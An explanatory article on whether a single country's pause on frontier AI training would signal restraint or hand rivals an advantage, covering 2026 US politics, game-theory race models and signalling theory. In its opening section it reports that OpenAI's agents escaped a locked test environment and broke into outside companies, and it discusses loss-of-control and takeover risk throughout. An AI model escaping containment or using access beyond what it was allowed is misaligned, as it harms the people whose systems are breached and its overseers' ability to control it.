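# Unilateral national pauses on frontier AI training: signal of restraint or gift to rivals

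## What a unilateral pause would be, and what the dispute is about

In a unilateral pause (or moratorium) on frontier AI training, one state halts by law the training of AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones, while no other state has promised to do the same. A slowdown lets training continue under a legal limit on its speed. The debate is mostly about the United States, whose companies build the most capable models, and China, whose companies are behind them. Supporters of a pause want time to deal with the dangers of these systems, above all loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. Opponents reply that a country that pauses alone lets its rivals gain ground.

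No country had adopted such a pause by early December 2026, as far as press coverage shows, so forecasts of its effects rely on models, analogies and partial evidence.

Pausing became a live political issue in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to disclosures by the American AI companies. On 4 June Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

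### Four choices that define a pause

Proposed laws called a "pause" differ widely in what they stop, how long the halt lasts, what legal force it has, and what condition ends it.

A law can stop training runs, the construction of new data centres, or the release of finished models. A ban on training stops the frontier from advancing. A ban on new data centres, like the one Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March 2026, lets developers keep training on existing compute (computing power, mostly specialised chips, used to train and run models), so its effect comes later. A ban on release still lets a developer use the model internally, which is a large gap if the model's main use is to help build the next one.

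The bill closest to a unilateral American pause is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version covers any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that a new federal department could adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. This covers more than frontier training, since the threshold depends on the number of operations and not on how a model compares with the newest ones. It could also be too narrow. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on an earlier proposal, warned that related technologies might make powerful AI possible with smaller systems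 or less training, which a size threshold would not cover.

Proposed durations run from months to a decade or more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Brookings expected that a fixed-term pause would lead to a new dispute as its end date approached, with some people asking to extend it and others to end it, and that companies would be unable to plan in the meantime.

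A pause that companies can legally ignore tells a rival little and protects nobody. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Brookings doubted that any existing federal or state body had clear authority to order a moratorium, and expected an immediate court challenge even to an act of Congress, partly on free-speech grounds. It also thought violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to obtain and have endless permitted uses. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* disagrees about the largest runs. It argues that training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that an evader would have to disguise what all of them were doing. Brookings can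 be right about small runs and the Mint article about the large ones that a pause on frontier training would cover.

A pause can end on a set date, when the government finishes some task at home, or when rivals do something. The Sanders–Casar pause would last until the new department had a full staff and had issued safety rules, regardless of what China did.

### Neighbouring measures

In a negotiated mutual pause, two or more states stop together and check each other's compliance. The Mint article describes a global version, a "hardwired pause", in which states would halt production of chips capable of training and allow only chips built for inference (running models that already exist). The plan relies on a supply chain that no single country owns. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, supplies the most advanced lithography machines, and it depends on mirrors from one German company.

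A company's own pause binds only that company. Anthropic, for example, moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic's management announced the delay and can also end it. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale internal research continued, and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safeguards were still inadequate in January.

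Ordinary safety regulation applies to models one at a time while AI development continues. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, for example, describes a draft bill from Anthropic under which the federal government could block a model only for an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, and only through federal judges in Washington.

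The line between regulation and a slowdown is blurry, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants a legally required waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. If only the United States enacted this, it would be a unilateral slowdown by the definition above.

### The two claims

One claim is that a pause could work as a costly signal, an action that is evidence of a state's intentions because a state with different intentions would be less willing to take it. Any government can say that it wants restraint, but one that secretly means to race would be much more reluctant to idle its own best laboratories, so a rival that sees a government do this has some reason to believe it. The hoped-for result is reciprocity, in which the rival restrains itself because the first state did. Reciprocity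 doesn't follow from belief alone, because a rival convinced that the pause is sincere could still decide to use it to overtake the first state.

The opposing claim is that a pause would cause leakage, meaning extra AI activity or progress abroad as a result of the pause. Researchers might emigrate, or investors might move their money to foreign laboratories. Progress that rivals would have made anyway is not leakage, but it causes relative loss by shrinking the pausing state's lead. Much of the public argument depends on overlooking this distinction.

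An example with invented numbers shows the difference between relative loss and leakage. Suppose the follower is eight months behind the leader, and the leader pauses for six months. If the follower continues at its previous pace, the leader will be only two months ahead when it resumes. Those six lost months are relative loss, with no leakage. Now suppose engineers and capital also move to the follower because of the pause, and it makes eight months' progress in six. The follower catches up, and the extra two months of progress are leakage.

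A government can try to reduce leakage, for instance by controlling what leaves the country. Any pause during which the rival keeps working causes relative loss, which shrinks only if the pause is shorter, the rival is slower or the rival also stops. This loss is also a large part of what a country gives up to send the signal. The two camps are therefore often looking at the same loss, which one sees as the reason to believe the signal and the other as the reason not to pause.

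The early form of the leakage objection already confused leakage with relative loss. Replying to the 2023 letter, Brookings pointed out that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, that foreign governments and companies would continue to invest in large systems, and that the resulting advances, know-how and jobs would put the United States at a disadvantage. If foreigners merely continued to invest, the United States would suffer a relative loss. To show leakage, Brookings would have needed evidence that foreigners would invest *more* because Americans had stopped, and its commentary included none.

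### Who wants what in 2026

The Trump administration and House Republican leaders reject any halt, citing competition with China. President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was "leading China on AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Two days earlier, he had warned on CNN that "China will overlap" the United States if the government even begins to regulate AI development, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*.

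Johnson also said that companies that want to slow down should do so. This is hard to square with his argument about China, because if all the leading American companies slowed down by choice, the lead would shrink just as it would under a statute. Under a voluntary slowdown, the companies could speed up again as soon as a Chinese model got close. That is a real advantage, but it is also why a rival might not take the slowdown seriously.

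Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in Washington on 8 September that nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him more bluntly: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." His forecast that China won't pause assumes that its choice does not depend on America's, which contradicts the signalling argument. By November Bessent was describing a US–China dialogue on testing practices and serious incidents, though *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it contained no commitment to slow development.

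The objection comes from at least one Democrat as well as from Republicans. Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania wrote in March, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China", according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). He was responding to the proposal on data centres, so his words are only indirect evidence of his view on a training ban.

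The best-known statement from inside the industry is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter by employees of the leading AI companies. It had 1,134 signatories at its launch on 28 July, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. A day later it had 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* in the newsletter thezvi, which reprinted the text. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". It asks for the ability to slow down later and does not call for a slowdown now.

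OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By one count that thezvi reproduces, which uses LinkedIn figures for staff numbers, only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories did not all want the same next step. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, while his colleague Jason Wolfe wanted to start with more openness at home about what the companies are training.

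Amodei wants slower progress but opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan that starts with placing outside evaluators inside companies, moves to coordination among democracies, and ends with coordination with China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

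Amodei's plan is weakest on China, by his own account. As *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) summarises it, American companies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because Chinese projects would otherwise move ahead. An agreement to limit the overall rate of progress is the hardest kind to get, since the temptation to cheat could be enormous. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

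Most campaigners for a pause want it to bind China too, a condition their critics tend to miss. The blogger Scott Alexander satirizes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A supporter proposes a bilateral, enforceable agreement with China, and an opponent replies that America must not pause unilaterally. The supporter suggests better objections (China might refuse, or sign and cheat, or the world might lose the benefits of AI), but the opponent keeps answering that China will race ahead while America stops. Alexander quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which says its proposed treaty "also needs to be signed by China", as well as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who both say they are not calling for a unilateral halt.

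"Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" Alexander's supporter complains. That seems a fair description of those campaigners, but it fits Sanders less well. In August he demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "pause AI development" and threatened Senate action if they did not. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* classed this stance as unilateral disarmament. His bill with Casar would direct the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders may well hope that every country stops, but the bill would pause advanced AI in the United States first, without waiting for any agreement.

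The bill went to committee in both chambers and has not become law. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original House sponsors, wants a pause at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1". When Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, Casar replied that the country needed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

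## When stopping alone is rational, and when a rival would follow

Bessent's forecast that China won't pause amounts to a claim in game theory: that racing is China's best choice whatever the United States does.

The relevant models mostly concern a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, or to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. None exactly represents a legal halt to frontier training, and the difference matters.

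### Two games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so two rational states both race, although both would be better off if both stopped. In a trust game, or stag hunt, each state prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. (Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can settle for a rabbit alone.) Both stopping and both racing are stable outcomes in this game, because neither state gains by changing course on its own.

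A signal of peaceful intentions can help only in the trust game, where a state may be racing only because it expects the other to race and would stop if it saw evidence otherwise. In a prisoner's dilemma, a rival would keep racing even if it were certain that the United States had stopped.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), derives a condition for whether two identical countries are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents loss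 of control, misuse and war. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings the harm c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a trust game if it is smaller.

With invented values of A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 1.2. If c is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 2, a country prefers to be careful when its rival is careful (7 against 6.2), but to accelerate when its rival accelerates (5 against 3.8). In this model, accelerating is the better response to an accelerating rival however large c is, because one country's acceleration already exposes both to the full danger.

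The LessWrong forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates how likely disaster must be for the race to become a trust game. In its model, whoever builds ASI loses control of it with probability q, a safe victory is worth V, and losing control is worth −D. A state whose rival has stopped can also stop and get zero, or build and expect (1 − q)V − qD. Stopping is better, and the race becomes a trust game, once q exceeds V/(V + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

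The post was a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who had argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas making AGI and "firing" it are the same act. A country cannot retaliate once its rival has succeeded, so Ash thought deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". Under the formula, the threshold is 50% only if disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good. One commenter questioned the large ratios, since a leader who expected ASI to end ageing might place a very high value on getting it soon. Ash's worry still applies to a country that stops alone, because it faces the same risk of disaster as before and has given up its own chance of winning.

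Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states deciding whether to race are in a trust game if, as the case for racing assumes, ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Such a technology, they argue, could provoke a rival to attack before the technology was finished, overpower its makers if they lost control of it, or let the few people in charge of it take over their own country. A state that accepts the assumption should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if it expected its rival to.

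Their own example shows why this doesn't yet justify stopping alone. Suppose the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own ASI, and a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back, with results it considers just as bad. It will then build. But the 20% is a guess about what China would do if the United States stopped, and if American restraint brought it below 10%, the United States would do better to stop.

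Katzke and Futerman also argue that a state needn't be sure its rival will hold back in order to do so itself. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. (Their printed table matches these payoffs only if each cell lists the second state's payoff first.) A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is this low because the payoffs put mutual restraint far above racing alone, so it depends on racing being as dangerous as they assume.

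### A leader and a follower

These models give neither country a head start, so they can't tell us whether being ahead makes it easier to stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not undergone peer review, model a leader and a follower. Each state chooses once between pausing and racing, and one of them eventually builds ASI. Five quantities determine the result:

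- Δ, the capability gap, is the size of the leader's advantage, with 0 for parity.
- σ, technological uncertainty, is how loosely the outcome depends on that advantage.
- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).
- C is the cost of loss of control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- s, the safety level, is the probability that the winner keeps control of its ASI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

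The 15% risk from racing is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). That is 50% at parity and 73% when the gap equals the uncertainty. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. For a state with winning probability p, its own safety level s₁ and its rival's s₂, the payoff is

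Payoff = p × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (1 − p) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

The first bracket is what the state gets if it wins, which depends on its own precautions, and the second is what it gets if it loses, which depends on the rival's precautions.

Setting the payoff from pausing equal to the payoff from racing gives the value of C above which a state pauses. There are four such thresholds, since each state may face a rival that pauses or one that races:

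- The leader pauses if the follower pauses: C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1
- The leader pauses even if the follower races: C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1
- The follower pauses if the leader pauses: C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1
- The follower pauses even if the leader races: C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both the leader and the follower race. In Safe Harmony, the only stable outcome is that both pause. In Trust, both of those outcomes are stable, as in the stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader finds it rational to pause, but the follower races on, hoping to overtake.

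### A worked example

Take W = 1 and σ = 0.2, with s = 0.85 for a racing state. B is then 0.75, so racing against a paused rival roughly doubles a state's odds of winning. The formulas give these thresholds for C:

| | At parity (Δ = 0) | With a lead (Δ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if follower pauses | 0.76 | any positive C |
| Leader pauses even if follower races | 2.16 | 0.70 |
| Follower pauses if leader pauses | 0.76 | 1.57 |
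| Follower pauses even if leader races | 2.16 | 3.63 |

At parity, both states race if C is below 0.76 and both pause if it is above 2.16. Between those values they are in Trust, where each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If C is 1, a state should pause only if it thinks there is at least a 70% chance that its rival will. If C is 1.5, a 30% chance is enough. This supports Katzke and Futerman's point that the confidence a state needs falls as the danger grows, though the required confidence is high only near the low end of the range.

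With a lead of 0.2, the leader is more willing to stop and the follower less. Once C passes 0.70, the leader pauses even against a racing follower, because it has a good chance of winning anyway and would rather win safely. The follower joins only above 1.57. In between is Subversion. The payoffs at C = 1 show what that means for each side:

| Who pauses | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Chance of catastrophe |
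|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.47 | 0.08 | 15% |
| Only the leader | 0.50 | 0.31 | 6.6% |
| Only the follower | 0.60 | 0.02 | 12.8% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0% |

The leader is slightly better off pausing alone than in a mutual race, but most of the benefit of its pause goes to the follower. The follower gains only 0.04 by racing on instead of joining the pause, and this lowers the leader's payoff by 0.23. In this example, even a small reward for pausing or penalty for racing would persuade the follower to join.

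The Trust band disappears once the lead exceeds about 0.12. Beyond that point each value of C has only one stable outcome, so neither state needs to guess at the other's intentions. This complicates the signalling argument. A comfortable lead makes it easier for the leader to stop, but it also makes proof of the leader's good intentions irrelevant to the follower's choice. The follower will stop if it fears ASI enough itself, and otherwise it will take advantage. A pause could still work by changing how dangerous the follower thinks ASI is.

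### What these results depend on

In this model, a state that pauses can still win by building ASI first. A leader with a lead of 0.2 has a 56% chance of winning if it pauses while the follower races, and a paused state at parity has a 32% chance. "Pausing" here is closer to building ASI slowly and carefully than to a legal halt. If a paused state could not win at all, the leader's payoff against a racing follower would be −0.15C if it paused and 0.62 − 0.15C if it raced, so it would never stop alone, however large C was. That agrees with the RAND model and the LessWrong post. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on the leader being able to resume in time. A six-month pause by a country eight months ahead might meet that condition, but an open-ended one probably wouldn't.

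The model also assumes that pausing removes all risk. Suppose instead that a pause slowed development just as much but left a 5% chance of catastrophe. With the same payoff function and Δ = 0.2, the leader would stop alone only if C exceeded about 1.55, and the follower would join only if C exceeded 2.66. The leader's threshold more than doubles, and the follower's rises by more than two-thirds. Whether either state should want a pause therefore depends a good deal on what researchers would achieve during it.

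The model also assumes that both states put the same value on C and know each other's payoffs. In reality, the follower decides whether to stop based on its own estimate of the danger. If Δ = 0.2 and Washington thinks C is 2 while Beijing thinks it is 1, Washington pauses and Beijing races. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates are rising, and cite open letters, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the international summit at Bletchley Park that year. Most of this is evidence about Western opinion, so it is weak evidence of the follower's threshold. Even in Washington the trend has not been steady, since the present administration rejects any halt.

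The model also assumes that both states choose at the same moment, whereas in a unilateral pause one goes first. This assumption understates the case for a pause. In the Trust band at parity, a state that paused first, visibly and permanently, would face a rival whose best reply was to pause as well, so it wouldn't have to guess what the rival expected. The pause has to be permanent because a rival that expects it to collapse has a reason to keep racing. In Preemption or Subversion, going first would not help, since the rival races whatever the first state does.

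### Races that unfold over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking AI developers that can change speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises steadily but more slowly than a developer advances at full speed. Whenever the more advanced developer is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If existing systems are already above the threshold, the danger in this model continues even after a pause, until safety work catches up.

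Each developer's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The speed of safety progress, as a fraction of top development speed, is g, and the effective danger of racing is h. If h is below (1 − g)(α − β), two developers that are level at the safety threshold can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If h is above (1 − g)α, mutual racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slows. Between the two values, racing and restraint are both stable. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patience all make restraint easier to sustain.

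In that middle range, a leader's decision depends on what the follower will do after it catches up. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where the leader is slightly ahead and exactly at the safety threshold, then slows down and lets the follower draw level. If the follower then slows too, both remain safe. If the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

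Even in the cooperative equilibrium, the follower keeps racing after the leader slows down, and matches the leader's pace only once it has caught up. If the United States and China behaved this way, China would respond to an American pause by training at full speed until it caught up, whether it planned to reciprocate or to overtake. Washington couldn't tell which China intended until the American lead was gone.

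In the repeated version of the RAND report's game, countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. They can sustain restraint by threatening that if one accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, so that the countries expect many more rounds of ordinary returns, and when mutual restraint yields more in those rounds than mutual racing. It weakens as AGI gets closer, because the game ends once somebody builds it. An early pause should therefore be easier to sustain than a late one. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another RAND model to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

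Knowing more about a rival can make restraint easier or harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when each developer's latest capabilities stay hidden until release, because a developer that cheats can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint survives only if that delay is short enough. An older model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), seems to point the other way. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get there sooner. The danger grows with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about each other. The two results are compatible because the teams in the older model decide only once, so a team that knows its rival is close knows that cutting corners could win the race. When developers make many decisions, seeing a rival's progress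 lets them respond to a breach before the rival gains from it.

### Does a close race make stopping easier?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some recent American ones. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that this gave the United States less reason to race, though many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. The paper compares the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent at mile zero, might sensibly run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race. At parity, each country has a serious chance of losing, so a country averse to that risk should value the race less.

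They also argue that if each extra step ahead is worth more than the last, because AI speeds up growth or further AI research, a country that already has a big lead gains the most from pulling further ahead. Two countries that are level would gain little from their first investments in racing, especially if each can match the other's.

The successors of Armstrong and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of parity. Roussel and colleagues say states are most tempted to cut corners when they are neck and neck. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, thinks any arms-control arrangement in a tight race would be "extremely unstable", because a state that fell months behind might never catch up.

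The worked example suggests that each side is right about a different decision. A *mutual* pause is stable from C = 0.76 at parity but only from C = 1.57 when the leader is ahead by 0.2, which fits Goldstein and Salib's argument. Pausing *alone* against a racing rival makes sense for that leader above C = 0.70 but at parity only above C = 2.16, which fits the fear of a tight race. Goldstein and Salib's analogy of runners who cancel a race together describes a mutual pause. Their momentum argument also counts against stopping alone, since the rival's gains would become more valuable the further it got ahead.

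### Which game are the United States and China in?

Much of the disagreement is about the size of C and W, which nobody has measured. People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma tend to treat victory as decisive and disaster as unlikely. Katzke and Futerman accept that victory would be decisive, but argue that this makes the race much more dangerous. The LessWrong post concludes that the fear of losing has no effect on whether a mutual pause is stable, since nobody loses if nobody builds.

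That last result depends on what happens after a pause. In the post, two states that stop get nothing, so with a 15% risk, disaster must be almost six times as bad as victory is good for a mutual pause to be stable. In Roussel and colleagues' model, somebody still wins safely after a mutual pause, and at parity a C of 0.76 is enough. A temporary pause, which only postpones the prize, should therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent ban, provided it makes the later attempt safer. But if the contest continues afterwards, the fear of losing it matters again.

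In the example with a lead of 0.2, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the follower's threshold for joining a pause from 1.57 to 0.80. A follower that expects to live tolerably well after coming second will stop with much less fear of catastrophe. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won describes a contest with W close to 1. If Beijing believes the same about an American victory, it has a reason to keep racing during an American pause.

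## What makes restraint believable

A state that pauses alone may be sincere, meaning it wants mutual restraint and would keep to it, or it may want its rival to relax so that it can pull further ahead later. The rival sees the same halt either way. Even in a trust game, a pause is useful as a signal only if it helps the rival tell which is true.

### When a cost is evidence

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic logic in 1973 with a model of the job market in which workers know their own ability but employers don't. Education doesn't make workers more productive in the model, but able workers can get it more easily, so employers can treat a qualification as evidence of ability. The political scientist Robert Jervis had drawn a related distinction for dealings between states in 1970. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of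 his work, he separated signals that a government can send "on the cheap" from indices, which are behaviour that requires a great sacrifice or is integral to what the state is.

A speech promising restraint is easy to give. Halting training requires a much greater sacrifice, but that alone doesn't make the signal credible. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal must require a sacrifice from a dishonest sender, but need not require any from an honest one. If honest and dishonest states would halt training equally readily, the rival learns nothing from the halt, however great the sacrifice.

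A pause therefore fully distinguishes sincere states from insincere ones if a sincere state gains at least as much from its rival's trust as it loses by pausing, and an insincere state gains less than it loses. Suppose, for illustration, that either state would gain 5 units from the rival's trust. If a sincere state would lose 3 by pausing and an insincere one would lose 8, only the sincere state pauses. If each would lose 3, both pause and the rival can't tell them apart.

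A six-month pause might hurt a state that plans to dominate others through AI more than a state that mainly wants safe systems, because the first has more use for its lead. The difference may be small, though, since a sincere state that fears domination also values its lead. Yoder thinks this is typical of reassurance. The most prominent reassuring gestures leave even an honest state more vulnerable, so honest states hesitate to make them, and dishonest states can hesitate without standing out.

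### How far a pause should change a rival's mind

In practice, some sincere states won't pause and some insincere ones will, so a pause can only change the rival's estimate of how likely the state is to be sincere. Suppose that estimate is 30% before the pause, and that sincere states in this position pause 80% of the time and insincere ones 20%. Out of 1,000 such states, 300 are sincere and 240 of those pause, while 700 are insincere and 140 of those pause. Of the 380 states that pause, 240 are sincere, so the rival's estimate should rise from 30% to about 63%.

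Now suppose that voters demand a halt, and this pressure makes insincere states pause 60% of the time. Then 420 insincere states pause alongside the 240 sincere ones, and the rival's confidence rises only to about 36%. The pause is much weaker evidence than before, even if it is just as long and expensive.

The result depends on the ratio between the rates at which sincere and insincere states pause. In the first case, a sincere state is four times as likely to pause as an insincere one, and in the second only a third more likely. To raise a rival's estimate that the state is sincere from 30% to 50%, the ratio has to be at least 7 to 3, so insincere states could pause no more than about 34% of the time. If the rival's estimate starts at 5%, even the stronger signal raises it only to about 17%.

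The reasons for a pause affect what a rival can infer from it. If Congress stopped frontier training because of electricity prices, fear of unemployment or an accident at an AI company, even a government that intended to dominate China might well have signed the same law. Yoder describes the general problem as ambiguity about which issue motivates the state sending the signal. A state with hostile aims has an incentive to pretend that its cooperative acts concern the issues its rival cares about most, and the rival knows this.

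A pause with a domestic motive still has some value as a signal. A government determined to dominate would presumably be more willing to overrule angry voters, which is why the example puts insincere states at 60% rather than 80%. An accident could also make a pause more persuasive, though less reassuring. If the country that knows most about frontier AI stops because its own systems frightened it, its rival has reason to think the technology is dangerous. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that danger matters more to a follower far behind than the leader's intentions do.

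### How big the first step should be

Offensive realist scholars doubt that states can ever reassure each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the realists' objection as a "Goldilocks problem". Restraint is too risky even for peaceful states when they feel insecure, but when exploitation is difficult or unlikely, hostile states can safely show restraint too, so it isn't evidence of peaceful intentions.

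The main reply is Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. In Yoder and Haynes's version of his model, two states choose twice whether to cooperate. A benign state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperating partner, while a hostile state gets 1 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits. Either kind gets −1 if it cooperates while the other doesn't, and 0 if neither does. These are the second-round payoffs, and first-round payoffs are α times as large.

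If there were only one round, a benign state should cooperate if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to be benign too. Of the 63% and 36% in the earlier example, only the 63% would be enough.

With two rounds, a first move can build the missing trust, provided α is neither too small nor too large. If t is the starting level of trust, the payoffs imply that only benign states cooperate in the first round when α lies between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t), with no upper limit once t reaches one half. At 30% trust, that range runs from 0.6 to 1.5. If α is below the range, a hostile state also sometimes cooperates, because it can give up a little now for the chance to exploit its partner later. If α is above it, a benign state is too afraid to cooperate.

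Proposals for graduated reciprocation in arms control begin with small steps, and Kydd concludes that a suitable first step always exists, however little the states trust each other. But in this version of the model, suitable sizes at 10% trust range only from 0.20 to 0.25, so two deeply suspicious states would have to choose the size almost exactly.

A unilateral pause fits the theory less well than this suggests. In Kydd's game both states move at once, so a hostile state that cooperates gives up the chance to exploit a partner that may also be cooperating. If the rival is certain to keep training during the pause, there is no such chance to give up. With the same payoffs, a benign and a hostile state would both lose α at first. If the rival then trusted the pausing state and stopped training, either type could receive 2, the benign state by keeping to the pause and the hostile one by breaking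 it. Both would therefore be equally willing to pause. A one-sided pause works as a signal only if an insincere state loses more from the pause itself, for instance because it values the lost lead more highly.

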